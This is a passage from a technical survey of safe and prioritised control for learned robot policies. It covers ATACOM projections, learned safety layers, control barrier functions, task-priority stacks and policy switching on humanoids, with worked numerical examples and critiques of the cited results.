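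Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall, μ is its distance from the wall in metres, and α(μ) = exp(βμ) − 1 with β = 10. The formula multiplies the requested speed by α/√(1 + α²). The robot therefore moves at 99.9 per cent of the requested speed at 30 centimetres from the wall, 86 per cent at 10 centimetres, 54 per cent at 5 centimetres and 10 per cent at 1 centimetre. Its speed is zero at the wall.

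Liu and colleagues used ATACOM to train a KUKA arm to play air hockey under 21 constraints, which kept the joints within their limits and the arm off the table. The policy scored in 87 per cent of attempts in simulation but only 12 per cent on the real table, where the puck and motors behaved differently. It was then trained on the real robot for 3,000 episodes, or about 24 hours. Its success rate fell at first, then rose to 71 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a planner, and the largest constraint violation in the evaluations stayed close to zero. This training required no new safety proof, because ATACOM's protection does not depend on the policy's parameters.

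The same formula also slows a robot that is trying to leave the wall. At 1 centimetre, the robot retreats at only 10 per cent of the requested speed, which wastes much of the early exploration. The newest version, ATACOM-DC, removes this defect. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it first cancels the drift, then calculates whether the proposed action would bring the robot closer to each constraint, and ignores the constraints the robot would move away from. In simulated control tasks, the robots learned significantly faster than with the original method, and in some tasks they also ended up performing better. Magliano and colleagues claim the same safety guarantee as before, assuming a perfect model and perfect constraints.

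### Time steps, model errors and motor limits

ATACOM's theory assumes that the command changes continuously, but a computer updates it at intervals. Suppose the same robot is 4 millimetres from the wall, with a requested speed of 1 metre per second and 50 updates per second. With β = 10, it moves 0.8 millimetres before the next update. With β = 100, which restricts the robot less when it is far from the wall, it moves 9 millimetres and crosses the boundary. Liu and colleagues found that higher values of β improved learning but required more frequent updates. Even with a correct model, 0.1 per cent of the simulated air-hockey episodes violated a constraint, mainly because of the 50-hertz control rate and imperfect tracking by the motors.

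Model errors have a limited effect if they are themselves limited. If the unmodelled part of the motion never exceeds a speed ω, and the Jacobian of the constraints never exceeds a size η, Liu and colleagues prove that the violation settles to at most

ηω/λ.

With η = 1, ω = 0.02 metres per second and λ = 10 per second, that is 2 millimetres. The model also has to include anything else that moves. In another simulation, a robot had to reach a target among ten obstacles, each moving in a circle at up to the robot's own speed. It succeeded in 90 per cent of runs when the controller knew the obstacles' exact velocities, 64 per cent when it estimated them from noisy positions, and 34 per cent when it treated the obstacles as stationary. The policy was a simple hand-written rule, so learning did not cause the drop in success.

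Some of the remaining failures occurred because several obstacles closed in at once and no safe motion existed. The guarantee assumes that a safe motion always exists within the motors' limits, and the designer has to choose constraints that make this true. Suppose a robot controls its acceleration, and the constraint lets it approach a wall at up to 2d metres per second, where d is its distance from the wall in metres. At 1 metre it may travel at 2 metres per second. If it can brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 1.33 metres to stop and hits the wall, although it obeyed the constraint until it had to brake. Liu and colleagues call the design of constraints that respect motor limits an open problem. In the air-hockey simulation, constraint violations were generally more common when the model's joint speed limits were higher than the real ones, because the tracking controller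 cut the commands down to the real limits.

### Lower tasks can still get stuck

A learned policy can escape some traps that an analytic lower task cannot, such as the U-shaped obstacle. The projection permits the necessary detour but doesn't help the policy find it. Lundell and colleagues' arm never learned to reach its target with obstacle avoidance alone, which they attribute to the type of network they used. Liu and colleagues warn that ATACOM considers only one step at a time, so a robot can get trapped between moving obstacles. They suggest adding a limit on the total constraint violation over the whole task, which the policy would have to learn to respect.

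### When a learned policy executes the command

A projection constrains only the command, and the resulting motion can differ from it. With ordinary motors the difference is usually small, but on many humanoids a second learned policy now sits below the analytic controller and moves the legs, so the difference may be larger.

*HuG* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a grasping system of this kind for the Unitree G1, a small humanoid. One network proposes hand positions from a view of the object. Inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles that put the hand in a given position, then sets targets for the upper body. It also sets two walking speeds, a turning rate and a pelvis height for the legs. A locomotion policy is trained by reinforcement learning to follow these commands while keeping the robot upright.

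The calculation assumes that the pelvis is at its commanded position. If the locomotion policy leaves the pelvis 3 centimetres too low, so is the hand, even when every arm joint is exactly at its target. If the pelvis also has an undetected tilt of 2°, a hand 0.6 metres away from it moves a further 2 centimetres. Peng and colleagues found that this drift put targets out of reach, which causes a grasp that needs centimetre accuracy to fail.

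HuG does not use a strict hierarchy, but adding one to the arm would not remove the problem. Write the velocity of the hand as

ẋ = J_a q̇_a + J_b v_b,

where q̇_a is the velocity of the arm joints and v_b is that of the pelvis. An exact projector for the arm makes J_aN_au = 0, so the elbow can swing without moving the hand relative to the pelvis. But the swing shifts the robot's weight, the locomotion policy reacts, and the pelvis may move and take the hand with it. The lower task then disturbs the higher one through J_bv_b, which the arm's projector leaves out. An analytic whole-body controller can include this effect in its model, whereas the response of a learned locomotion policy has no simple equation.

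Peng and colleagues added a compensator that compares the pelvis position used in the calculation with the position computed from the joint readings. It smooths the difference over time and shifts all the targets to match. They tested the system in simulation on two sets of objects, at table heights from 0.10 to 0.90 metres. Without the compensator, it succeeded in about 0 per cent of trials on tables below 0.40 metres and in 59 to 81 per cent on tables between 0.70 and 0.90 metres. The complete system succeeded in 81.1 and 71.4 per cent of trials with the two sets on tables of 0.10 to 0.35 metres, and in 87.4 and 79.8 per cent on higher tables.

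Peng and colleagues attribute the pattern to pelvis drift that grows as the robot squats lower. The curve records failed grasps, although they call it a direct measurement of drift. Some of the loss may instead arise because they selected the network's training grasps with the compensator switched on. Smoothing also makes the compensator slow to correct sudden movements.

A grasp plan that passes geometric checks can still fail when a learned policy has to carry it out. Peng and colleagues ran each planned grasp in simulation with the complete controller and kept it for training only if the robot lifted the object, stayed upright and moved its hand accurately enough. This test rejected 73 per cent of the grasps that had already passed checks for reach and collisions. In 40 trials on the real robot, the system succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent when it was trained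 on grasps that had not been tested this way.

Peng and colleagues describe the learned grasps as feasible "by construction", but this is weaker than a projector's guarantee because the network may propose a new grasp that fails the test every training example passed. Applying the bound ηω/λ to such a robot would require a maximum drift speed for the locomotion policy that holds in every state, which training does not provide.

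### Tasks that nobody can differentiate

All of these projections start from a function that someone can write down and differentiate. Lundell and colleagues used the distance of the hand from a plane or cylinder, and for the air-hockey robot the function was the height of the elbow above the table. ATACOM needs the constraint, its Jacobian, and a model of how the commands change the state.

Many policies are learned because their task has no such formula. The wiping policy had to recognise ink in a camera image, and an engineer could write a formula for contact with the arm but not a rule for telling ink from black foam. Folding a shirt neatly or handing someone a cup without startling them presents the same difficulty. The scheme works well when such a task has the lowest priority, because the projection needs no formula for the task it restricts, but when the task has the highest priority,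 the engineer has no J₁ from which to build a projector.

Some constraints fall between these cases because they are clear in principle but hard to write as a formula, such as keeping clear of a person or an irregular shelf. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) extends ATACOM to these constraints with a neural network that estimates the distance to the nearest surface. The policy then acts in a null space that is exact for the estimated constraint.

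## Does a learned safety layer keep the guarantee?

If nobody can write a formula for a constraint, a robot can learn the constraint from data, as the extension of ATACOM does when it estimates distances. A designer can then apply it through a safety layer, a final step that changes the policy's proposed action as little as needed to satisfy the constraint. This gives the constraint strict priority over whatever task the policy pursues. The policy can't override the layer, but the layer enforces the learned constraint, which may differ from the real one.

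### A learned linear constraint

Write a₀ for the action that the policy proposes in state s. The safety layer finds the action a that minimises

½‖a − a₀‖², subject to c(s, a) ≤ C.

Here c(s, a) is the value of a safety signal, such as a joint angle or a temperature, after the action, and C is the signal's limit.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learned this function from recorded steps. They assumed that the signal changes in proportion to the action:

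c(s, a) ≈ c(s) + gᵀa,

where c(s) is the current signal and a neural network computes the slope g from the state. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and the measured signal after each step. If only one constraint matters at a time, the optimisation has a simple solution:

a = a₀ − λg, with λ = max(0, (c(s) + gᵀa₀ − C)/gᵀg).

When the predicted signal is within its limit, λ is zero and the layer leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, the layer removes just enough motion along g to bring the prediction down to the limit.

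For example, suppose the hand of a two-joint arm is 5 millimetres from a wall. Turning the first joint by 1° moves the hand 3 millimetres towards the wall, and turning the second by 1° moves it 4 millimetres, so g = (3, 4). The policy proposes a₀ = (1, 1), in degrees, which would move the hand 7 millimetres. That is 2 millimetres too far, so λ = 2/25 = 0.08 and the layer subtracts (0.24, 0.32). The corrected action, (0.76, 0.68), moves the hand 2.28 + 2.72 = 5 millimetres, which brings it exactly to the wall.

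Suppose the network has learned the slope as (3, 3). It predicts that the hand will move 6 millimetres, so λ = 1/18 and the layer subtracts only about (0.17, 0.17). The hand actually moves 5.83 millimetres and ends up 0.83 millimetres inside the wall.

A proposal of (−4, 6) makes the error much worse. The learned slope again predicts 6 millimetres, so the layer makes the same small correction, but the hand moves 10.8 millimetres and goes 5.8 millimetres into the wall. Whenever the layer intervenes, the violation is

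(g − ĝ)ᵀa,

where ĝ is the learned slope. This has the same form as the priority error of a projector built from a wrong Jacobian, and large joint motions that should cancel magnify it in the same way.

Dalal and colleagues trained the slope on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, then trained a policy by reinforcement learning with the layer in place. In their simulations, an object had to stay inside a bounded region. They report that the policy never violated a constraint during training and learned faster than without the layer. They set the limits slightly inside the real boundaries to leave room for inertia, and such a margin can also absorb small errors in the slope. Their claim of no violations excludes the random episodes, which ended when the object violated a constraint. A real robot would have to collect this initial data in some other way or accept the violations.

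The assumption that only one constraint matters at a time can fail in a corner. If a robot touches two walls with slopes (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the policy proposes (1, 1), the formula corrects for one wall and leaves (0, 1), which drives the robot into the other. Dalal and colleagues saw no such problem near corners in their simulations, and suggest merging two walls into one signal, the distance to the nearer wall. A general solver for quadratic programs (optimisations with a quadratic objective and linear constraints) also handles several constraints at once, but takes more computation. A humanoid would probably need such a solver, because it can reach a joint limit, a torque limit and a balance limit at the same time.

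### Control barrier functions

Looking one step ahead is not enough for a robot with inertia, which can obey its constraint until it is too late to brake.

A control barrier function takes this into account. It is a function B of the robot's state, with B ≥ 0 in the states the robot may occupy, which are called the safe set. The controller constrains B's rate of change so that the robot never leaves this set. For a robot that drives at a wall and can brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared, B can be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, d − v²/(2 × 1.5). At 1 metre from the wall and 2 metres per second, B is 1 − 1.33 = −0.33, so the robot is already outside the safe set although it has not touched the wall.

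Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, give the usual form of the constraint:

Ḃ(x, u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0,

where x is the state, u is the command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(B) = 2B, for example, B can shrink no faster than e^(−2t), so it never reaches zero. For most robot models the constraint is linear in u, so a safety layer can find the closest permitted command with a quadratic program.

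A valid barrier function must be negative in every unsafe state, and in every state where it is zero or positive, the robot must have at least one command that satisfies the constraint. Engineers can construct such functions for simple systems, but the exact methods require too much computation as the number of state variables grows. Training a neural network as the barrier function scales better, but Yang and Sibai write that it loses the correctness guarantees.

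### When a value function can serve as a barrier

Reinforcement learning already trains a value function V, which estimates the future reward from each state. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy et al., 2023) proves that V can act as a barrier if it is accurate enough.

They reward the robot with 1 for every safe step and end the episode when it enters an unsafe state. With a discount factor γ, the exact value function V* has two separate ranges:

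- If the robot can stay safe forever, V* = 1/(1 − γ).
- If it will enter an unsafe state within k steps whatever it does, V* is at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

Let H be the maximum number of steps a doomed robot can take before it enters an unsafe state. For γ = 0.99 and H = 10, a safe state has a value of 100 and a doomed state has a value of at most 9.6. A threshold R between these values separates safe states from doomed ones, so V* − R is a valid barrier function.

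A learned value function V can replace V* if

|V(x) − V*(x)| < ε for every state x, with ε < γᴴ/(2(1 − γ)),

and the threshold is at least ε away from both ranges. The bound on ε is half the gap between the ranges, so no error below it can make a doomed state look like a safe one. In the example it is about 45. (The paper gives 47, which doesn't match its own formula.)

The bound shrinks the longer a robot can be doomed before it fails. Tan and colleagues call the bound very permissive, and for H = 10 it is, but it falls to 18 for 100 steps, which is two seconds at 50 commands per second, and to 0.33 for 500 steps. The theorem also assumes that the robot's motion is deterministic.

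The main difficulty is that the bound must hold for every state. Training a value function reduces its temporal-difference (TD) error, the mismatch between a state's value and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If this error were below 0.45 in every state, the value function would be within 0.45/(1 − 0.99) = 45 of the exact one, just inside the bound. But training reduces only an average of the squared error, and a robot that learns to stay safe rarely visits the states near failure, so those states count for little in the average.

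Tan and colleagues tested this with a pole balanced on a moving cart. A plain network learned to keep the pole up for 493 of 500 steps on average, the usual measure of success, but it met the barrier conditions in only 48 per cent of sampled states. When they used the network to filter random actions, episodes lasted about nine steps.

Tan and colleagues improved the barrier by limiting the network's output to the possible range of values, training it directly on examples of unsafe states, and starting episodes from more varied states. The best version met the conditions in almost all sampled states, but some episodes still ended in a violation. They attribute this to the test, which checks samples and so gives only statistical evidence. They also say that provable guarantees are impossible without any knowledge of the system's dynamics. For a small network and a known model, a neural-network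 verifier might supply the missing bound.

The choice of training data also mattered in simulated walking robots, where barriers trained on existing recordings filtered random actions. In two of three robots, barriers trained on recordings of random actions protected better than those trained on an expert's recordings or a mixture of the two.

### Barriers that judge actions directly

Using a barrier function of the state to check an action requires predicting where the action leads, so the safety layer needs a model of the robot while it runs. *State-action control barrier functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2023) instead makes the barrier a function of the state and the action, Q_B(x, u), and the layer permits an action if Q_B(x, u) ≤ 0. (The sign convention is reversed here, so negative values are safe.) The function is valid if every safe state has at least one permitted action and every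 permitted action leads to another safe state.

This resembles the action filter in prioritised soft Q-decomposition, but the threshold is fixed at zero, so the layer can reject a bad action without first finding the best one. The 2023 paper also restricts the network to functions that are quadratic in the action, which makes the safety layer a convex optimisation problem that a robot can solve quickly.

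A later paper, He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, learns such a function without any model and calculates how much error it can tolerate. In one version, the network learns from an expert controller that keeps the robot safe from some set of starting states. Suppose the learned functions break the barrier conditions by at most ε for every relevant state and action. The robot then stays within its constraints if the designer makes two adjustments:

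- The safety layer permits actions up to Q_B ≤ (1 + β)ε/(1 − β) instead of 0, because the errors might otherwise leave the robot with no permitted action.
- The learned barrier keeps a margin of 2ε/(1 − β) from the real constraint.

The parameter β lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value requires a stronger pull back into the safe set. For a simulated car, He and colleagues found an error of ε = 0.083 with β = 0.1, which requires a margin of 0.18, and they used 0.2. With β = 0.9, the same error would require a margin of 1.7 in an area that extends only 2.6 in each direction from the centre.

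The error bound is again the weak point. He and colleagues checked the conditions at all the training samples and used Hoeffding's inequality to extend the result to other states with high confidence. Hoeffding's inequality requires the samples to be independent of the function being tested, but the network was fitted to these samples, so it will usually do better on them than on new ones. Checking the conditions on fresh samples would make the argument stronger, though still statistical.

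Another version trains the network by reinforcement learning, without an expert. No error bound covers this version, because the learning problem has no discounting and the errors can in principle grow without limit. But it found a larger safe set, so He and colleagues used it in their main comparison. They ran each controller from 141 starting states and compared their filter with one that learns a model of the car and a separate barrier. The table gives the percentage of runs that violated a constraint.

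| Policy | No filter | Learned model and barrier | State-action barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the goal, ignores obstacles | 41.8 | 20.6 | 0 |
| Heads for the goal, steers away from obstacles | 18.4 | 19.1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 29.1 | 20.6 | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for violations | 17.7 | 10.6 | 0 |

The state-action barrier clearly works better here, and He and colleagues suggest that the other filter does worse because the errors in its model and its barrier add up. But all 141 starting states lay inside the safe sets of both barriers, so a valid barrier would have prevented every violation, and five runs of the reinforcement-learning policy still failed. Even the perfect scores are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

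In the comparison, the learned filters were also faster than a predictive controller. With a long enough horizon, the predictive controller violated no constraint either, but it took at least 33 milliseconds per command, while the policies with the state-action barrier took less than 5. The predictive controller also used the car's equations, which the learned barrier did not.

### Learning a constraint from demonstrations

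These methods still need someone to say which states are unsafe. Yang and Sibai address constraints that people respect but find hard to specify, such as not driving too close to the car in front. Their method needs a model of the system, a reference controller that pursues the goal without regard for safety, and demonstrations by an expert who pursues the same goal safely. If the reference controller passes through a region that the expert avoids, the region is probably unsafe.

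The method works as follows:

1. It runs the reference controller, filtered by the current estimate of the constraint, from random starting states.
2. It trains a classifier to tell the states visited in these runs from the states the expert visited.
3. It repeats both steps with the improved classifier until the runs resemble the demonstrations.
4. It uses the classifier to label new simulated states as safe or unsafe, and trains a barrier function on these labels.

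To separate errors in the labels from errors in the barrier, Yang and Sibai trained a second barrier on the true labels. The collision rates, in per cent, were:

| Simulated system | Labels inferred from demonstrations | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot avoiding a circle | 0 | 0 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Car at constant speed | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 | 1.5 |

The quadrotor has six state variables, more than any of the others. Its high collision rate is partly due to a shortcut that speeds up training by searching a coarse grid of commands. Without the shortcut, the rate fell to 9.3 per cent. Two earlier methods of learning barriers from demonstrations had collision rates of 66 and 75 per cent. Even with perfect labels of which states are safe, the quadrotor crashed in 1.5 per cent of runs, so the learned barrier was still not valid.

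The inferred constraint can also be too strict. The classifier tends to mark places as unsafe if the expert had no reason to go there. The point robot never collided, but it reached its goal in only 81 per cent of runs. The designer also has to choose the score above which the classifier counts a state as unsafe, and Yang and Sibai found that the results depend strongly on this choice. In prioritised control, an overcautious constraint at the top level is safer than a missing one, but it leaves less freedom for every lower task.

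### Stacks of learned tasks

A safety layer has only two levels. Notomista (2023), in *A Constrained-Optimization Approach to the Execution of Prioritized Stacks*, combines any number of learned tasks in one quadratic program. Reinforcement learning trains each task separately and produces a value function Vᵢ, which here is the expected remaining cost and falls to zero as the robot completes the task. At every step, the controller then finds the command u and the slack variables δ that minimise

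‖u‖² + κ‖δ‖², subject to V̇ᵢ ≤ −σᵢ + δᵢ for every task i, and Kδ ≥ 0.

Apart from a scaling factor, σᵢ is the rate at which the cost has to fall for the robot to follow the best policy for task i alone. The slack δᵢ is the amount by which the controller may fall short of that rate, and κ sets the price of slack. The order of tasks is in the matrix K. If task i is more important than task j, a row of K requires

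δᵢ ≤ lδⱼ,

where l is much smaller than 1. The designer can change the order while the robot moves by changing K, without retraining any task.

This order is relative, not strict. In the robot with one joint, task A requires a velocity of 1 and the less important task B requires 0. With slack, A requires a velocity of at least 1 − δ_A and B allows a velocity of at most δ_B. For l = 0.01 and κ = 1, the program gives δ_B = 1/1.01 and δ_A = 0.01/1.01, so A falls short by about 1 per cent. If B instead requires a velocity of −99, δ_B rises to about 99 and δ_A to 0.99. The joint then barely moves, so B has almost entirely overridden A despite its lower priority. Weights in a soft-priority controller have the same weakness.

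Notomista proves that the costs converge to values that satisfy KV = 0, where V is the list of all the tasks' costs. For two tasks this means V_A = lV_B, so the cost of the important task settles at a small fraction of the other's, but not necessarily at zero. The proof makes three assumptions:

- All the constraints are active, meaning that each holds with equality. If a lower task is easy to satisfy and its constraint has room to spare, the theorem does not apply.
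- The robot has no drift, so it stands still when the command is zero. This suits a robot modelled by its joint velocities but excludes one that can fall over or coast.
- The cost that each task was trained on is positive in every state and for every command.

The theorem applies to the learned value functions, not to the tasks they represent. If a network wrongly assigns a low value to a state in which the hand is far from its target, the controller can satisfy the priority order for the learned functions and still leave the hand there. The proof also relies on an exact value function being zero only when the task is complete, and an approximation may not have this property.

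In simulation, Notomista gave six mobile robots four tasks. All six had to form a hexagon, and three of them each had to reach a separate point. For the first 15 seconds, the three points had priority, and the robots reached them while the hexagon broke up. Then the hexagon had priority over the points, and the robots formed it again. In the last 15 seconds, the hexagon had the highest priority and one robot's point had the second highest, so the whole formation moved until that robot reached its point. Tasks that could not be combined with higher-priority tasks stayed unfinished, as the order required.

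Notomista warns that the robots may not follow the priority order when they cannot achieve the relative costs it prescribes. The program still has a solution, but performance can degrade even on high-priority tasks. In hierarchical quadratic programming, such a conflict would degrade only the lower-priority task.

### Extended set-based tasks

Notomista and colleagues use a similar program for extended set-based tasks, in which a task is a set of acceptable values instead of a single target. A function h describes the set as h(σ, t) ≥ 0, where σ is the task variable and t is time. The controller treats h as a barrier function, which keeps the robot inside the set and also draws it in from outside. Ordinary tracking is the special case

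h = −½‖σ − σ_d‖²,

which is zero only when σ equals its desired value σ_d and negative everywhere else.

The framework also covers torque-controlled robots, including those with torque limits, so it does not need to assume that the robot has no drift. The order of tasks remains soft, but Notomista and colleagues derive conditions under which lower-priority tasks do not influence higher ones. An engineer writes each function h by hand. A learned barrier could replace h in the program, but the result would then depend on the learned barrier being valid.

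### Output layers for known constraints

When an engineer can write down the constraint, a final layer can make the network satisfy it exactly. *HardNet* (2024) describes such layers for constraints that are linear in the network's output, up to a constant, with coefficients that may depend on its input. The task equation J₁(q)q̇ = v₁ has this form. In the two-hinge arm, the network without a projector commanded (1.02, 0.01), which turned the forearm at 1.03. A final layer can move this command to the nearest one that satisfies the equation. It subtracts 0.015 from each joint velocity and gives (1.005, −0.005), which turns the forearm at exactly 1.

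The constraint holds from the start of training, even for inputs unlike any in the training data. The layer guarantees this by construction, under the same conditions on the model and the motors as a projector. Because the layer is part of the network, the network learns with the correction in place, which it can't do when a designer adds the correction after training.

*HardNet* proves that, for linear constraints, a network with such a layer can still approximate any function that satisfies the constraints. This holds if the network is deep enough and each of its layers has at least as many units as the network has outputs and at least one more than it has inputs. For an arm with 14 inputs and seven outputs, 15 units per layer are enough. The theorem measures the approximation error as an average over the inputs, so the lower task may still go badly wrong in a few states, even though the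 constraint holds in all of them.

For nonlinear constraints that define a convex set, no general formula gives the nearest permitted output. *HardNet* instead proposes running an optimisation solver inside the network. It proves a similar approximation theorem for this version, but presents it as a conceptual framework. BarrierNet, published in 2023, applies a related idea to robot safety by building differentiable control barrier functions into the network.

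*HardNet* gives all the constraints equal priority and ranks the network's own output below them, so there are two strict levels. If the constraints conflict, the layer has no valid output. For example, if the forearm must turn at 1 and neither joint may turn faster than 0.4, no command satisfies both requirements. HQP with the limits ranked first would return (0.4, 0.4) and turn the forearm at 0.8.

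A designer can still put several strict levels above a learned task by having HQP solve the known tasks first. When these tasks consist of linear equations and inequalities, the commands that are optimal for all of them form a convex set, and the last layer can move the network's output to the nearest point in that set. The network is then at the lowest level, as in Lundell and colleagues' hierarchies.

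## Do learned policies change smoothly when priorities change?

A robot often has to reorder its tasks while it moves. A learned system can do this by switching between trained policies, blending the outputs of several policies, or giving a single network the priorities as input. Analytic transition methods change a projector gradually, which exactly protects the tasks ranked above those being reordered. The learned methods have no projector, so they need another way to ensure continuity and protect the higher-ranked tasks.

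### Switching from one policy to another

Suppose policy A is trained for the old task order and policy B for the new one. If the robot switches from A to B in state x, the command jumps by π_B(x) − π_A(x). Both networks may be smooth, but training them separately does not ensure that they output the same command in x.

The jump need not disturb the most important task. If both policies achieve task 1 exactly, J₁π_A and J₁π_B both equal v₁, so the jump lies in the null space of task 1. In the two-hinge arm, the commands (1, 0) and (0, 1) both turn the forearm at a rate of 1. Switching between them changes each joint's velocity by 1 but doesn't change the forearm's rate. If the policies have errors e_A and e_B, the forearm's rate jumps by J₁(e_B − e_A).

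A rate limiter caps how far the command may move in one step, so it bounds the jump whatever the policies output. *Behavior–Realization Separation for Constrained Physical Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) replaced one hand-designed control law with another while a controller with such a limit was running. The commanded force jumped by at most 3.02 newtons at a switch, below the limit of 3.6 newtons. The paper states that this does not establish continuity of the control law or stability.

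A rate limiter can break the protection of task 1, as can a speed limit that clips each joint separately. Suppose the command switches from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the limiter lets the shoulder's speed change by 0.1 per step and the elbow's by 0.2. After five steps the command is (0.5, 1), and the forearm turns at 1.5 instead of 1. If the limiter instead scales both changes by the same factor, the command goes through (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and so on, and the forearm keeps turning at 1.

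*Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (Grandia, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) relies on training to keep motion continuous when the robot switches policies. Its two-legged entertainment robot has separate policies for standing, walking and short animated sequences. Each policy receives the last two actions as inputs, and training encourages smooth actions, so the incoming policy starts close to where the outgoing one stopped. The recorded joint targets stayed continuous across the switches. The robot also delays the switch from walking to standing until both feet are on the ground. It ran in public for about ten hours without a fall. This is good practical evidence, but it does not rule out a sudden change in joint targets if the robot switches in a state where the two policies would output very different actions.

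A heavy robot's velocity can look smooth even if its motor commands jump, because a sudden step in velocity would take an enormous force. *Tree Learning* (2026) reports that a humanoid's centre of mass sped up from 0.8 to 2.0 metres per second during an automatic change of skill, without a step in velocity. It also reports no acceleration spikes, which is more informative.

### BAT

*BAT* (Baek, Kim and Ha, 2026) measured how often a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid completes long sequences of motions when it can switch between two fixed policies. The decoupled policy controls the upper body and the legs separately, and generally tracks arm motions better. The coupled policy imitates whole-body motion, tracks the legs better and is steadier when running. Switching between them therefore acts like changing the priority between arms and legs, although neither policy enforces an order of priority.

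BAT chooses a policy five times a second:

1. One predictor encodes the last half-second of the reference motion as four tokens from a learned vocabulary and proposes a policy.
2. Another predictor, trained by reinforcement learning, also uses the robot's own state.
3. If the two proposals agree, the robot follows them.
4. If they disagree, a router checks how common the last second or so of tokens was in the training data. It follows the state-aware predictor for familiar sequences and the motion-only predictor for unfamiliar ones.

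At a switch, the controller adds an offset e to the incoming policy's joint targets, so that they start from the robot's current posture. The offset then decays according to

ë + 2√k ė + ke = 0.

If e starts at rest, the fraction left after t seconds is (1 + √k t)e^(−√k t). With √k = 10 per second, for example, 74 per cent is left after 0.1 seconds and 20 per cent after 0.3.

Motor torque can still jump even when the motion starts from the current posture. The joint controllers pull each joint towards its target like a spring. If a knee supports weight with a target 0.2 radians beyond its actual angle and a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian, the spring supplies 20 newton-metres. Taken literally, the published formula moves the target to the actual angle at the switch, so this torque drops to zero. Baek and colleagues don't report torque jumps.

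The table gives the percentage of sequences that the robot completed without falling.

| Controller | Training sequences (650) | New combinations of known motions (70) | New motions (160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAT | 85.2 | 70.0 | 71.3 |
| Learned blend of both outputs | 66.8 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
| Simple learned switch | 66.8 | 47.1 | 36.9 |
| Decoupled policy only | 52.2 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| Coupled policy only | 29.2 | 28.6 | 23.8 |

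BAT clearly improves on both fixed policies, but it still failed in 15 to 30 per cent of sequences. The results don't show that switching is safer than blending. The simple learned switch, which used the same handoff as BAT, did no better than the blend on the training sequences and worse on the others. BAT's advantage therefore seems to come from choosing the right policy at the right time.

On 8,261 single motions, BAT completed 95.6 per cent, compared with 93.6 per cent for FALCON, the basis of the decoupled policy, and 92.7 per cent for TWIST, the coupled one. Its tracking scores fell between theirs:

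| Controller | Upper-body tracking | Lower-body tracking |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 0.978 | 0.752 |
| BAT | 0.964 | 0.859 |
| TWIST | 0.948 | 0.908 |

These are averages over whole motions, so they don't show whether an important task briefly failed at a switch. The tests on the real robot were demonstrations, with three trials each. Baek and colleagues note that poor tracking on hardware can destabilise the switching because it changes the inputs to the state-aware predictor.

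The number of falls can also be the wrong measure if another task matters more than staying upright. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) studies a humanoid that runs into trouble during acrobatics and switches either to a policy that aborts the manoeuvre or to one that falls protectively. Always aborting gave the fewest falls, but the robot hit its head in 5.0 per cent of runs. A rule that chose between the two policies reduced head impacts to 2.2 per cent of runs, but the robot fell in 26.2 per cent. On hardware, the abort policy returned the robot to a stance in 17 of 19 trials.

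### Stability when policies alternate

Two policies that are each stable can make a robot unstable if it alternates between them, just as a spring that stiffens at the end of every swing adds energy. One remedy is a minimum time between switches. Suppose each policy has its own Lyapunov function, which shrinks at a rate λ while that policy runs, and that changing from one function to the other at a switch raises the value by at most a factor μ. If the robot keeps each policy for at least T seconds, the value is multiplied by at most μe^(−λT) from one switch to the next. This factor is below 1 if

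T > ln μ / λ.

For μ = 4 and λ = 2 per second, T must exceed 0.69 seconds. BAT may switch every 0.2 seconds, and Baek and colleagues give no Lyapunov functions from which to calculate a safe switching interval.

In practice, engineers set such intervals by trial. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization of a Cart-Pole System* (2026) warns that poor switching between swinging a pole up and balancing it can cause rapid oscillation. The controller's designers adjusted the switching thresholds so that it stayed longer in each mode. *ELEVATE* (2026) lets a four-legged robot switch from climbing down a wall to walking only after its tilt has stayed below 0.20 radians and every joint speed below 1 radian per second for 0.3 seconds. Such conditions make a handover safer but delay it, which is a problem if a task needs priority immediately.

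### Blending two policies

A blend sends the command (1 − a)π_A + aπ_B and raises a gradually from 0 to 1. If both policies are continuous, so is the command. If task 1 is linear in the command and both policies achieve it, the blend does too:

J₁[(1 − a)π_A + aπ_B] = (1 − a)v₁ + av₁ = v₁.

Every average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) turns the forearm at 1. If the policies have errors e_A and e_B, the blend has a priority error of (1 − a)J₁e_A + aJ₁e_B. For example, if one policy turns the forearm 0.03 too fast and the other 0.05 too slowly, the equal blend is 0.01 too slow. If both are too fast by these amounts, the blend is 0.04 too fast. The blend's priority error never exceeds the larger of the two policies' priority errors.

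Blending commands also preserves linear inequality constraints. If two commands satisfy the same control barrier function constraint, and the constraint is linear in the command, every weighted average of them satisfies it.

But many learned policies, including BAT's, output target angles for the joints, and the position of a hand is not linear in the joint angles. For example, suppose an arm moves in a plane, has two 30-centimetre links, and must place its hand 30 centimetres in front of the shoulder and 30 centimetres above it. It can do this with the shoulder at 0° and the elbow at 90°, or with the shoulder at 90° and the elbow at −90°. The average of these postures, 45° and 0°, is a straight arm with the hand 18 centimetres from its target.

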